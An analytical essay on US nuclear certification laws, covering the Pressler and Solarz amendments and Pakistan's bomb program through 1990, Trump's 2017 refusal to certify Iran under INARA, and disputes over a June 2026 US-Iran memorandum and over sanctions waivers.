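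This certificate is defensible if Pakistan had the uranium for a bomb but had not made a core. But to enforce his own red line on enrichment, the president would have had to act in 1986, whatever the law required. The certificate made it easier not to act, because it let the administration say officially that Pakistan did not possess a bomb, while the evidence of broken promises all concerned enrichment.

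The certificate also gave officials a reason not to press Zia too hard. According to the Wilson Center, they feared that they could not certify if Pakistan told them the truth about its program. Zia had promised not to "embarrass" the United States, and his denials helped him keep that promise, though few in Washington believed them.

### 1987: a smuggler and a second law

In July 1987 American customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani businessman based in Canada. He had tried to buy maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in enrichment centrifuges, and beryllium, a metal used in the part of a bomb that supplies the first neutrons. He had also tried to bribe a customs official to get an export license. His partner, Inam Ul-Haq, a retired Pakistani brigadier whose firm bought equipment for Kahuta, escaped arrest by leaving the United States.

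The arrest meant that aid could also be cut off under another law. In 1984 agents had caught a Pakistani named Nazir Ahmed Vaid trying to smuggle out krytrons, electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon, and prosecutors had settled for deporting him. Representative Stephen Solarz, a New York Democrat, responded with an amendment that Congress passed in August 1985, the same month as Pressler's. It cut off aid to any country that illegally tried to export American goods that would significantly help it make a nuclear device. Unlike Pressler's amendment, it let the President waive the cutoff for the sake of "the common defense and security".

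Officials argued over when the President had to decide. Lawyers at the State and Justice Departments wanted him to have as much discretion as possible, including the option of waiting for the trial, because an earlier finding might prejudice the jury. Solarz replied that Congress had meant the President to act once he thought it more likely than not that the smuggling had occurred. Adelman worried that the State Department would "lawyer their way around" the amendment. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), which collects these papers, consists mostly of documents from Adelman's agency and so covers his side more fully than the State Department's.

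In August, Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost flew to Islamabad and told Zia the United States had information that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 percent. Zia laughed it off and replied that Washington would "have to accept my word". He denied that Pervez had worked for the government and said the steel had at least twenty other uses.

The waiver of the Symington amendment expired at the end of September, which suspended new aid. The administration was asking Congress for a six-year package of about $4 billion, and officials told reporters in November that they would soon issue the Pressler certificate to help the package pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan*.

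Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to certify without delay, but Adelman wrote to Reagan on November 21 asking him to wait. He pointed out that deliveries would not resume until December anyway, and that withholding the certificate would keep pressure on Pakistan to stop enriching uranium and rein in its smugglers. He also wanted Reagan to invoke the Solarz amendment, so that Pakistan would not think it was "business as usual". Two weeks earlier, he had suggested delaying both the certificate and the Solarz waiver until January.

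In the November memo, as the National Security Archive summarizes it, Adelman disagreed with Shultz about whether signing the certificate quickly or slowly would better serve American policy. He did not tell Reagan that it would be false. Both men treated a statement of fact as something to bargain with. The law left room to choose the timing because it set no date within the fiscal year. But if the President can sign early to win a vote in Congress or delay to put pressure on Zia, Congress can learn little about Pakistan's bomb from either the certificate's arrival or its delay.

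On December 17 a jury found Pervez guilty on five of eight counts, including conspiracy and attempting to export beryllium without a license. The same day, Reagan sent Congress his third certificate, again stating that Pakistan had no bomb. Twelve days later the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that Pakistan's smuggling network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding".

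On January 15, 1988, Reagan formally acknowledged the smuggling and waived the penalty. In his finding, which Pressler quotes, he confirmed that Pakistan had meant to use the goods "in the manufacture of a nuclear explosive device". In a statement that day, the White House referred to "crucial nonproliferation criteria which Pakistan continues to honor" and argued that cutting aid would be unlikely to achieve what the laws' sponsors wanted (Reagan Library 1988). The decision released the first $480 million of the new package, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Agrees to Continued Aid to Pakistan*.

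Within a month, the President certified that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of a Pakistani bomb and also found that Pakistan, while receiving that aid, had been smuggling American materials to build one. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. In the Solarz finding, the President told Congress an unwelcome truth, and he could do so without ending the aid because a waiver was available. Under the Pressler amendment, admitting that Pakistan possessed a bomb would have ended the aid. Representative James Leach had complained that summer that the Solarz amendment put the administration so much "on the spot" that a waiver was virtually inevitable. He was right about the waiver, but the amendment did first produce an honest finding.

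Congress was not wholly persuaded, and it renewed the waiver of the Symington amendment only until April 1990 instead of for the six years Reagan wanted. Pervez later won the right to a new trial, pleaded no contest to one count of illegally exporting beryllium, was sentenced to time served, and left prison in April 1990.

### 1988 and 1989: the last two signatures

Much of the evidence about Pakistan's program was public by November 18, 1988, when Reagan signed his last certification. The New York Times had reported that American officials believed Pakistan had enough uranium for four to six bombs. Before his death that August, Zia had told visiting Americans that Pakistan's nuclear capability was good enough "to create an impression of deterrence". Reagan signed without qualification, but his letter to Congress warned that if Pakistan's capabilities kept growing, future presidents might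 find it difficult or impossible to make the required judgment with any certainty.

By the time Bush inherited the problem, Pakistan had a new government under an elected prime minister, Benazir Bhutto. She told Congress in June 1989 that Pakistan did not have a bomb and did not intend to make one. Pakistan's army and president ran the program, and it was unclear how much control she had over it. CIA director William Webster told a Senate committee that year that Pakistan was "clearly" developing a nuclear capability.

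The forecast was also becoming harder to defend, because Pakistan wanted more F-16 fighters and the planes could carry nuclear weapons. On August 2 a State Department official assured a House subcommittee that none of Pakistan's F-16s, including those it was about to buy, was "configured for nuclear delivery". Press reports that year described Pakistan modifying its F-16s for that purpose. Richard Barlow, a Pentagon analyst, objected internally that Congress was being misled.

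Bush signed the certification on October 5, 1989. Officials who took part later told researchers that they had certified Pakistan that year knowing it had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. That alone would not make the certification false, since the law did not mention the red lines. A 1993 National Security Council report to Congress is more damaging, because it stated that Pakistan's efforts had "culminated with the capability to rapidly assemble a nuclear device if necessary" by the end of the 1980s.

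Of the certifications, Bush's in 1989 has held up worst. The administration's own earlier definition, which Adelman had quoted, counted the ability to assemble a device "in a short period of time" as possession. If the 1993 report was right, then by that definition Pakistan probably possessed a bomb when Bush certified that it did not, or very soon afterward. The officials of 1989 may not have known what their successors concluded four years later. They may also have adopted the stricter requirement that a specific part exist.

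Some scholars would reject the earlier certifications too. *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, a chapter that draws on American archives, dates Pakistan's status as a covert nuclear power to perhaps 1979. That date makes sense only if "covert nuclear power" means a country with a determined weapons program. In 1981 the State Department's analysts thought that Pakistan could probably build a workable device but would not have the material for a test until 1983, and getting the material took longer than that. A design without uranium isn't a nuclear device under any of the definitions in the table.

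### The missing signature

In the spring of 1990 an uprising in Kashmir brought India and Pakistan close to war, and Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to calm both governments. Around then, American intelligence agencies concluded that Pakistan had machined uranium metal into bomb cores. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later gave a slightly different date, saying on television that Pakistan had "machined 6 nuclear warheads" in July.

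Presidents had been able to sign earlier certifications because the bomb's core was missing. American officials told Pakistan that Bush could certify again only if it destroyed the cores. Pakistan's leaders were willing to freeze the program but refused to give up what they already had. The country was also in a political crisis. Its president had dismissed Bhutto in August, and a caretaker government could not easily have surrendered the bomb weeks before an election.

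Members of Congress were also losing patience. In September Solarz urged Bush to end the aid, and at a hearing on October 2 he complained that the United States kept warning Pakistan but did not follow through. By then the new fiscal year had begun without a certification. Bush did not announce that Pakistan had a bomb, and the law did not require him to.

The cutoff was incomplete. Pressler listed what continued, including aid already in the pipeline, food aid, joint training exercises, and commercial sales of munitions and spare parts, even for the F-16s Pakistan already had.

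But Pakistan did not get the 28 additional F-16s it had on order. American military credits were paying for 11 and Pakistan itself for 17, at a cost of about $650 million. The planes stayed in the United States, and the American government and the manufacturer kept Pakistan's money. By Pressler's count, Pakistan used about $150 million in American credits on the 11 planes after the cutoff had begun.

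Pressler had little sympathy for Pakistan. He told the Senate in 1995 that it had known about both the law and its own bomb program when it ordered the planes, although he acknowledged that the army had not always told civilian leaders what it was doing. He proposed selling 11 of the planes to the Philippines and 17 to Taiwan, and using some of the proceeds to compensate Pakistan. President Clinton was open to a sale, but none went through. The United States settled the claim in December 1998 with cash, wheat and other goods.

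### Did the evidence change, or the need for Pakistan?

Many Pakistanis believe that the United States used their country to defeat the Soviet Union and then dropped it. The declassified papers partly support this view. According to the Wilson Center's summary of them, Washington never let the nuclear issue force a decision on aid until 1990, after the Soviets had left Afghanistan. In December 1987 Norman Wulf, then acting director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had warned the State Department that without real nuclear restraint by Pakistan, the United States was unlikely to sustain the relationship "in a post-Afghanistan environment".

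The dates fit this explanation less well. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and Bush signed a certificate almost eight months later. The war was still going on then, and it was still going on in October 1990, when Bush did not sign. On both dates, the government the Soviets had installed held Kabul and the United States was arming its opponents through Pakistan, so the continuing war does little to explain why he signed in 1989 but not in 1990.

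The difference between the two Octobers was the cores. Pakistan's foreign secretary publicly acknowledged in 1992 that the country had them, so the United States had not invented its conclusion. Washington asked Pakistan to destroy the cores and offered to resume the certificates in return. That demand also suggests that officials were not looking for an excuse to leave, since they could have used the enrichment, which they had known about since 1986.

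The government also did not act as if it welcomed the break with Pakistan. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress extended the waiver of the Symington amendment for another year in November 1990, a month after the cutoff. That left the missing certificate as the main obstacle to aid. In April 1991 Bush asked Congress to abandon the certification requirement, promising to treat nonproliferation as a high priority "irrespective of whether such a policy is required by law".

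The cores therefore explain better than the Soviet withdrawal why the certificates ended in 1990 and not a year earlier. The war still mattered, because it had affected how hard officials looked for a reading that would let the President sign. In 1986, with Soviet troops in Afghanistan, they read "possess" narrowly enough to certify despite Adelman's doubts about the uranium. If the troops had still been there in 1990, someone might well have argued that a core in one building and explosives in another did not yet amount to a device. That would have contradicted the State Department's lawyers, but their report was never official policy. We can't test this, and the Bush administration's internal papers on the 1990 decision would be more useful than anything declassified so far.

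### A discriminatory law, and whether it worked

Pakistan objected to the amendment mainly because it named only Pakistan. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had a stock of plutonium outside international inspection, yet no president had to certify anything about India. Pakistanis also saw the law as punishing the weaker of two rivals, since the loss of American weapons widened India's conventional advantage.

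Pressler rejected the charge that his amendment discriminated against Pakistan. He said that Congress had granted Pakistan special waivers of the nonproliferation laws on eight occasions, and that no other country had ever received or needed a waiver of the same sanctions, so any discrimination had been in Pakistan's favor. He added that Pakistan had violated the Symington and Glenn amendments and India had not. That point is weaker than it sounds, because Congress passed both laws after India's 1974 nuclear explosion. But he was right that the Pressler amendment applied only to Pakistan partly because Congress had already given Pakistan special help.

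It is harder to tell whether the amendment slowed Pakistan's program. Pressler claimed that the cutoff achieved what $5 billion in aid had not, because Pakistan then stopped producing highly enriched uranium. Pakistan did halt production in the early 1990s, but by then it had enough material for several bombs, so the halt was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been in 1985. It also kept its cores, refused inspections unless India accepted them too, and, according to press reports Pressler cited, went on acquiring missile parts from China.

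His argument was better supported for the 1980s. The forecast was based on the theory that Pakistan would feel safe enough to do without the bomb if it had modern American weapons, but Pakistan made its biggest advances toward the bomb while the aid was at its highest. Defenders of the aid can still say that the program would have gone faster without it, as the CIA's analysts had predicted. No evidence from those years can rule that out, which is the problem with certifying a forecast of this kind.

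The best argument for the amendment is that it gave Pakistan a reason to stop short of making a bomb's uranium core. Pakistan had enough uranium for a core by 1986 at the latest, but American intelligence did not conclude that it had made one until 1990. Technical difficulties may explain some of the delay, but for several years hundreds of millions of dollars a year in aid depended on Pakistan not having a core. Pakistan could also tell from the amendment how much it could do without losing the aid, and it used those years to prepare everything else a bomb required.

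After 1990 the United States had little left to withhold, and Congress later loosened the law with a series of exemptions. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month. Kerr and Nikitin (2011) estimated in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* that by 2011 Pakistan had about 60 to 90 warheads and was producing material for more.

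## Iran: a certificate due every 90 days

In 2015 the Obama administration was negotiating the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), under which Iran would limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The administration did not plan to submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Congress responded with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA), which passed the Senate 98–1. Obama signed it on May 22, before negotiators had reached a deal. INARA gave Congress time to vote down a deal before any relief began, and it required the President to tell Congress every 90 days afterward whether four conditions still held.

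Congress failed to block the deal that summer. Iran then shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and filled the core of a plutonium-producing reactor with concrete, as Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* recounts. The IAEA verified these steps in January 2016, and the United States and the European Union suspended their main nuclear sanctions.

Congress designed the certificate to check a president who wanted to keep the deal. In January 2017, Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, became responsible for issuing the certificate.

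### Four conditions in one signature

The President could certify only if all four conditions held. The Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017) lists them:

1. Iran is verifiably and fully implementing the agreement.
2. Iran has not committed a material breach that it has failed to cure.
3. Iran has not taken any action that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons program.
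4. Continued sanctions relief is "appropriate and proportionate" to the verifiable steps Iran has taken to end its illicit nuclear program, and is "vital to the national security interests of the United States".

The conditions on implementation, breaches and weapons work mainly concern Iran's conduct. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and intelligence agencies can look for secret work. Officials still have to use some judgment. For example, a material breach is one that benefits Iran's nuclear program, shortens the time it needs to get a weapon, or undermines the purpose of the agreement, and people can disagree about whether a breach undermines that purpose.

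The condition on sanctions relief is different because even if Iran kept all its promises, the President could still judge the relief disproportionate to what Iran had done in return. Inspectors can't measure that. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Compliance Certification and Why It Matters* calls it a subjective judgment with no basis in the JCPOA. Before the refusal, the paper warned that a missing certificate would not necessarily mean Iran had broken the deal.

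The Pressler certificates also combined a fact with a policy argument, but a president who doubted the argument had a strong reason to sign anyway, because refusing would have ended aid to Pakistan. Under INARA, a president could refuse with much less serious consequences.

### What happens without a certificate

If the President does not certify, the sanctions do not return automatically. Congress gets 60 days in which it can use a fast procedure to restore them. Meanwhile, the President can keep renewing the waivers that suspend the sanctions, and so can refuse to certify a deal without leaving it.

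A report that Iran has committed a material breach opens the same 60-day window. The steps are as follows:

1. Within 10 days of receiving credible information about a potentially significant breach, the President must pass it to Congress.
2. Within another 30 days, the President must report whether the breach is material and whether Iran has cured it. This report opens the window. The initial notice does not.
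3. During the window, the majority or minority leader of either chamber can introduce a bill to restore sanctions. The bill must name the sanctions and may restore only some of them, but it cannot add new ones.
4. Committees have 10 legislative days to consider the bill. It then goes forward even if the committee has voted against it.
5. The House can take up the bill three legislative days later and debate it for two hours. The Senate gets 10 hours of debate, with no filibuster, so a simple majority can pass it.

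The bill still needs the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Once it is law, the President cannot waive the restored sanctions.

Reporting a breach is harder than withholding a certificate. A president who alleges a breach has to describe what Iran did and whether the problem persists. The Congressional Research Service expected the other parties to the deal to ask whether the IAEA agreed and whether Washington had given the agency its evidence. But the Arms Control Association found it unclear whether a president who only withholds the certificate has to give Congress any evidence.

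### 2017: two certificates and a refusal

The Trump administration issued its first certificate on April 18, 2017, and its second on July 17. In the second, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson said that Iran had complied with the deal and had taken no action, "including covert activities", that could significantly advance a weapons program. The next day General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that, based on the evidence given to the intelligence community, "it appears that Iran is in compliance". On July 21 the commission of countries overseeing the deal met and welcomed Iran's continued adherence.

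On July 25 Trump told the Wall Street Journal that he would be "surprised" if Iran was found compliant in 90 days. The next certificate was due on October 15, so he made this prediction almost three months before anyone could have the evidence for that period.

Nothing the IAEA published that summer supported the prediction. On August 31 its director general, Yukiya Amano, reported that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments, as every IAEA report since January 2016 had found. Iran had twice exceeded the deal's 130-metric-ton limit on heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country produce plutonium. Inspectors confirmed this in February and November 2016, and Iran exported the surplus each time. By August 2017 it had 111 tons.

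The record on military sites was less complete. The IAEA was also checking compliance with a section of the deal that bans work useful for designing a bomb, but it had not reported whether it had asked to visit any military facilities. It could use other methods to check compliance, including open sources and intelligence from governments. The missing information gave critics a reason to want more inspections, but it was not evidence that Iran was cheating.

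Trump's cabinet did not support a refusal to certify. *Trump Sets U.S. Up to Violate Iran Deal* (Davenport, 2017) reports that in the weeks before the deadline, Tillerson acknowledged that Iran was complying with the deal, and Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, said that it served American security. On October 13, Trump announced that he would not certify.

### The legal ground and the speech

In a letter to Congress that day, Tillerson wrote that he was "unable to certify" that continued sanctions relief was appropriate and proportionate to what Iran had done. In the passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, he does not accuse Iran of breaking the deal. He also does not address the other half of the sanctions condition, whether the relief was vital to national security. Mattis had just defended the deal on that point.

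| Condition | What officials had said by October 13, 2017 | Ground for refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| Full implementation | IAEA reports and the July certificate supported it | No |
| No uncured material breach | Certified in July, after Iran had corrected both heavy water excesses | No |
| No significant step toward a weapon | Certified in July | No |
| Relief is proportionate | Certified in July, but Trump now disagreed | Yes |
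| Relief is vital to US security | Certified in July, and Mattis still defended the deal | No |

Trump went much further in the speech, telling the public that Iran was "not living up to the spirit of the deal" and had committed multiple violations. As an example, he cited the two times Iran had exceeded the limit on heavy water. Both happened before he took office, and his administration had since certified twice that Iran was fully implementing the deal. The Congressional Research Service found that his claims of violations contradicted statements by the IAEA, the other parties and the U.S. government itself.

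His argument about the "spirit" of the deal relied on Iran's missile tests and its support for armed groups in the region, neither of which the JCPOA covered. A UN resolution endorsing the deal "called on" Iran not to test missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, and American officials under both Obama and Trump had described the tests as "inconsistent with" the resolution without calling them violations. Iran's arms shipments appeared to clearly violate the resolution, but they did not breach the nuclear limits.

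Trump also made an argument that did fit the legal ground. He said sanctions relief had rescued Iran's government from severe pressure at home, while the limits on its nuclear program would expire, after which Iran could "sprint" toward a bomb. People can reasonably disagree about whether that was a fair exchange. But someone who heard only the speech would probably have thought the President refused to certify because Iran was cheating.

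### Congress lets the window close

The refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a simple majority, and Republicans controlled both chambers. But Trump had asked Congress instead to make the expiring limits permanent under American law and to address Iran's missiles. Congress could not use the simple-majority procedure for that, because it covered only bills restoring sanctions the United States had waived.

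Senator Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, outlined a plan along the lines Trump wanted. Sanctions would return automatically if Iran's "breakout time", the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, fell below a year. The JCPOA was expected to keep breakout time at about 12 months for its first ten years and then let Iran expand enrichment. Corker's plan would therefore have punished Iran for enrichment the deal allowed, and Davenport thought the plan would itself violate the deal.

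An ordinary bill like Corker's needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it could not pass without some Democrats. Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, had opposed the deal in 2015, but he called the refusal "reckless" and rejected the idea that Congress should legislate to fix problems of Trump's "own making". Leaders in Congress let the deadline for the fast procedure pass in December without using it, and Corker's plan never became law.

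The deal continued for the time being. An American ambassador told a UN meeting on October 23 that the United States would keep meeting its commitments. Britain, France and Germany refused to reopen the agreement but offered to work on missiles separately, and Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said Iran would not be the first to leave. In January 2018 Trump renewed the sanctions waivers but warned that he would not renew them again unless the Europeans agreed to fix the deal. On May 8 he withdrew the United States from the deal, and by November 5 the Treasury had restored all the sanctions.

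Trump did not need INARA to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service had concluded that he could probably restore sanctions without Congress's approval, mostly by declining to renew waivers. His refusal to certify had put pressure on Congress and the Europeans for several months before he made the decision himself.

### Was the refusal justified?

Congress had asked the President to judge whether the bargain was worth it, and he said it was not. He could not honestly have certified that the sanctions relief was proportionate if he believed the opposite. Tillerson's letter identified the condition Trump thought had failed, without inventing an Iranian breach to justify the refusal. If Congress had wanted a purely factual report based on the IAEA's data, it could have left out the sanctions condition.

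The refusal also left the factual findings of April and July in place. An administration that disliked the deal had twice certified that Iran was complying with it, which made those findings more convincing than the same findings from the administration that had negotiated it.

But nobody pointed to anything Iran had done between July and October that made the relief less proportionate. The deal's expiry dates had not changed, and Tillerson had certified the condition in July. Either Trump had held the same view all along and the April and July certificates did not express his judgment, or he had changed his mind and owed Congress an explanation. The July interview suggests that he had largely decided before the review began. Cardin complained that the refusal came without "factual or material evidence". That objection is weaker against a policy judgment than against an accusation of cheating,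 but Trump had made such an accusation in the speech.

The refusal was lawful, and the President was more honest in the letter than in the speech. Congress had made the confusion easier by requiring a single certification to cover both Iran's conduct and American policy. It could have required the President to answer each condition separately, so that a president who disliked the deal would still have to state whether Iran was complying with it.

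### The duty after the withdrawal

INARA did not specify what should happen to the certificates if the United States left the deal and Iran stayed in. The three House chairmen who accused the State Department of slanting and withholding parts of the compliance report argued in the same May 2019 letter that the certification requirement still applied.

They had some support in the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) notes that INARA has no expiry date and survived the American withdrawal. The President could still have reported whether Iran was implementing the JCPOA, but not whether "continued" sanctions relief was proportionate, because the relief had ended. A missing certificate also no longer mattered much in practice, because it would have given Congress a fast way to restore sanctions that Trump had already restored.

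Even so, Congress lost information just as Iran moved from compliance to open breach. In July 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on enriched uranium. The next month the State Department published the compliance report in which it declined to assess whether Iran was keeping the deal. The executive branch was then no longer giving a regular public judgment of Iran's conduct through either certifications or compliance reports. The IAEA still reported the quantities of enriched uranium, and Iran announced many of its own steps.

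President Biden kept Trump's sanctions and did not reach a new agreement. The UN Security Council's sanctions returned on September 28, 2025 (Davenport, 2025, *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed*). INARA remained law, but there was no agreement for a president to certify.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel bombed Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it again on February 28, 2026. After a ceasefire in April, Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding on June 17 to end the war and negotiate a nuclear deal within 60 days. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes the memorandum's 14 paragraphs. Iran reaffirmed that it would not "procure or develop nuclear weapons" and agreed that its enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site under IAEA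 supervision, by a method still to be settled. It also promised to keep its nuclear program as it was until a final deal. The United States promised to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports immediately and to end all its sanctions as part of the final deal.

INARA covers any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran" under which the United States commits itself to act, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. The International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, by the law professor and former State Department lawyer Orde Kittrie, concludes that the memorandum clearly qualifies. The memorandum contains promises about Iran's nuclear program and committed the United States to lift its naval blockade and issue the oil waivers.

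The Congressional Research Service set out the opposing argument before it had seen an agreed text. INARA does not define "nuclear program of Iran" or say how closely an agreement has to relate to it, so a promise only to negotiate limits later, with nothing to verify now, might fall outside the law. Parts of the memorandum fit that description, since it left enrichment and most other nuclear questions to the final deal and contained almost no means of verification.

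But Iran's promise to freeze its program applied at once, and the law's definition does not depend on whether an agreement can be verified. The narrower reading would also have the odd result that a president could avoid congressional review by getting vaguer promises from Iran. The case for coverage is more persuasive because the Just Security article accepts it, even though the article supports going ahead with the memorandum and the opposite finding would have helped that position.

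### The papers Congress did not get

INARA requires the President to send Congress several documents within five days of reaching an agreement with Iran. Some are meant to show whether Iran's compliance can be verified.

| Required by INARA | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The text of the agreement | Sent on June 18 |
| Side agreements and related papers | Apparently not sent |
| The Secretary of State's report on verification | Apparently not sent |
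| The President's certification of the agreement | Apparently not sent |

The side papers may have been important. Vice President JD Vance said that the deal included "gentlemen's agreements", some written and some oral. The envoy Steve Witkoff reportedly mentioned a letter inviting IAEA inspectors to Iran's nuclear sites. Without the letter, Congress couldn't tell how much access Iran had offered. After the first talks, Vance spoke of discussing inspections within days, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan for access to the bombed facilities.

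The verification report would have had to assess whether the United States could tell if Iran was keeping its commitments and whether the IAEA had enough access to investigate suspicious sites. After the 2025 war, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and barred it from the bombed sites, so a frank report would have been awkward.

The missing certification is separate from the one due every 90 days. When an agreement is reached, the President must certify that it meets American nonproliferation objectives and provides an adequate framework to ensure that the nuclear activities it permits will not contribute to a weapon. Kittrie thought this would be difficult to certify for a text with no safeguards of its own, and expected that a president who tried would describe the memorandum as a step toward a better agreement. Blaise Misztal of JINSA, a Washington policy group, made the same point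 in the title of *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable* (2026).

INARA also bars the President from easing statutory sanctions for 30 days after sending an agreement to Congress. The Treasury issued a license for Iranian oil sales four days after Congress received the text. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, revoked the license on July 7 and replaced it with one that only allowed buyers to wind down their business by July 17, according to its notice *Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License* (2026). The 30 days would have ended on July 18, so if INARA applied, the original license was unlawful for as long as it existed.

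### The unpublished opinion

The administration's public statements about Congress were hard to reconcile. On June 16, Trump told reporters that he had not thought about sending the deal to Congress but liked the idea (Zengerle, 2026, *Lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal*). The same week, Vance said officials were "quite confident" that they could temporarily lift the sanctions without Congress's approval. He cited an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch normally treats as binding.

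The administration did not publish the opinion and apparently did not share it with Congress, so outsiders don't know whether the office found that INARA did not cover the memorandum at all or only that INARA allowed this license. An argument that the relief was temporary would be weak, because the law forbids the President to waive or "suspend" sanctions during the review.

If INARA did not cover the memorandum, the President would not have had to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with it, or report a major breach, and Congress would have had no fast procedure for restoring sanctions. With a secret legal opinion to that effect, the administration could have avoided deciding whether to certify.

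The opinion would be difficult to challenge in court. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, thinks the President probably lacked the authority to lift the sanctions. But he expects a lawsuit to fail because few people could show that they were personally harmed, as a court requires, according to Semafor.

### Enforce the law or repeal it

Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reported on June 15 that senators of both parties said Congress had to review the deal. The next day, Senate Republican leader John Thune was still trying to get the text. Republican senator Thom Tillis asked how he could take a "secret deal" seriously.

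Outside Congress, the strongest pressure came from groups that wanted tougher terms for Iran. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank with hawkish views on Iran, urged Congress to block the oil license, using INARA if necessary. It estimated that the license had freed 67 million barrels of stranded oil, worth $8 billion to $9 billion, before anyone had verified any Iranian concessions.

Congress had limited means of responding. The Congressional Research Service found no expedited procedure in INARA for a resolution disapproving the deal. Such a resolution would have had to pass in the ordinary way, with the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate, and then survive a veto. INARA's expedited procedure applies only later, when a president has missed a certificate or reported a breach. *Policy Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, the think tank's lobbying arm, told members that INARA did offer expedited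 consideration of a resolution of disapproval.

In *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Kittrie and Duncan Hollis, another former State Department lawyer, asked only that the administration either comply with INARA or explain why it did not apply. They agreed on this despite disagreeing about Iran policy. Even if the Justice Department was right, publishing its opinion would have let Congress check the reasoning and amend the law if it disagreed.

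Just Security's article argued for repealing INARA instead. The memorandum promised immediate relief, but INARA prohibited it for about 35 days, including the time allowed for sending the documents. The President could therefore either ignore the law or obey it and risk a return to war. The article argued that INARA had always been a poor form of oversight and had become dangerous now that one document covered both a ceasefire and nuclear promises.

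Congress could have resolved this conflict without repealing all of INARA. The article's fallback was to amend the law so that relief could begin during the review. Congress would then have kept the verification report and the 90-day certificates, which do not delay a ceasefire. The negotiators might also have avoided the problem by promising the oil waivers for the end of the review period, though Iran might not have agreed to wait.

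The memorandum collapsed before Congress settled any of this. Fighting resumed in late June, and the United States revoked the oil license on July 7, after attacks on three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The 60-day period for negotiating a final deal ended on August 17 without one, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. Even under Kittrie's reading of the law, the first 90-day certificate would probably not have been due until October.

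As of early December 2026, INARA was still law and the Justice Department's opinion did not appear to be public. If the department concluded that the law does not cover agreements like the June memorandum, a president could rely on the same opinion for the next interim deal with Iran.

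## Waivers and certificates left unsigned

When a country fails a condition in American law, the President can sometimes avoid both signing a false certificate and imposing the penalty. Congress may have included a waiver in the law, or it may pass an exemption later. The condition may be worded loosely enough for the President to sign, or the President may send Congress nothing.

| Way out | How it works | What Congress and the public still learn |
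|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The President continues the aid without certifying the condition | That the President could not or would not certify it |
| Later exemption | Congress removes some aid or trade from the penalty | Who voted for relief, while the unfavorable finding stands |
| Softer standard | The President certifies something easier | Only that the easier condition holds |
| Silence | The President sends nothing | That a deadline passed, but not why |

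A president benefits from leaving a certificate unsigned only if doing so carries no penalty. Aid to Pakistan ended when the President did not sign the Pressler certificate, but leaving the Iran certificate unsigned had no consequences for the President once the United States had left the nuclear deal. Congress can also assign the task to another official, as it did with the intelligence director's June 15 assessment.

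Some waivers are much harder to use than others. *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 1999) describes two that apply after a country tests a nuclear weapon. To allow loans by the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender that supports American exports, the President need only find that lending is in the "national interest". To waive the main sanctions, the President must wait for Congress to pass a resolution allowing a waiver, then give specific reasons why the sanctions would seriously harm nonproliferation goals or endanger national security.

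### Pakistan: relief without a certificate

After Bush left the Pakistan certificate unsigned in 1990, Congress reduced the penalty in stages. In September 1995 the Senate voted 55–45 for an amendment by Hank Brown, a Colorado Republican, which became law the following February. It limited the Pressler amendment to military aid, so economic aid could resume. It also let Pakistan collect about $368 million worth of military equipment it had ordered before the cutoff, though not the F-16s. Supporters thought it unfair for the United States to keep both Pakistan's money and the equipment it had bought.

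Pressler opposed any change to his law, from a one-time waiver to repeal. Critics called it inflexible, and he made "no apologies" for that. He argued that Pakistan's military would benefit most from renewed aid, which gave the country a tangible reason to meet the condition.

The Brown amendment weakened that incentive because Pakistan got equipment and economic aid without giving up its bomb cores. A week before the amendment became law, a newspaper reported that China had sold Pakistan thousands of ring magnets for its enrichment centrifuges. But nobody had to pretend that Pakistan had no bomb, because senators had voted by roll call to help a country that the President could not certify.

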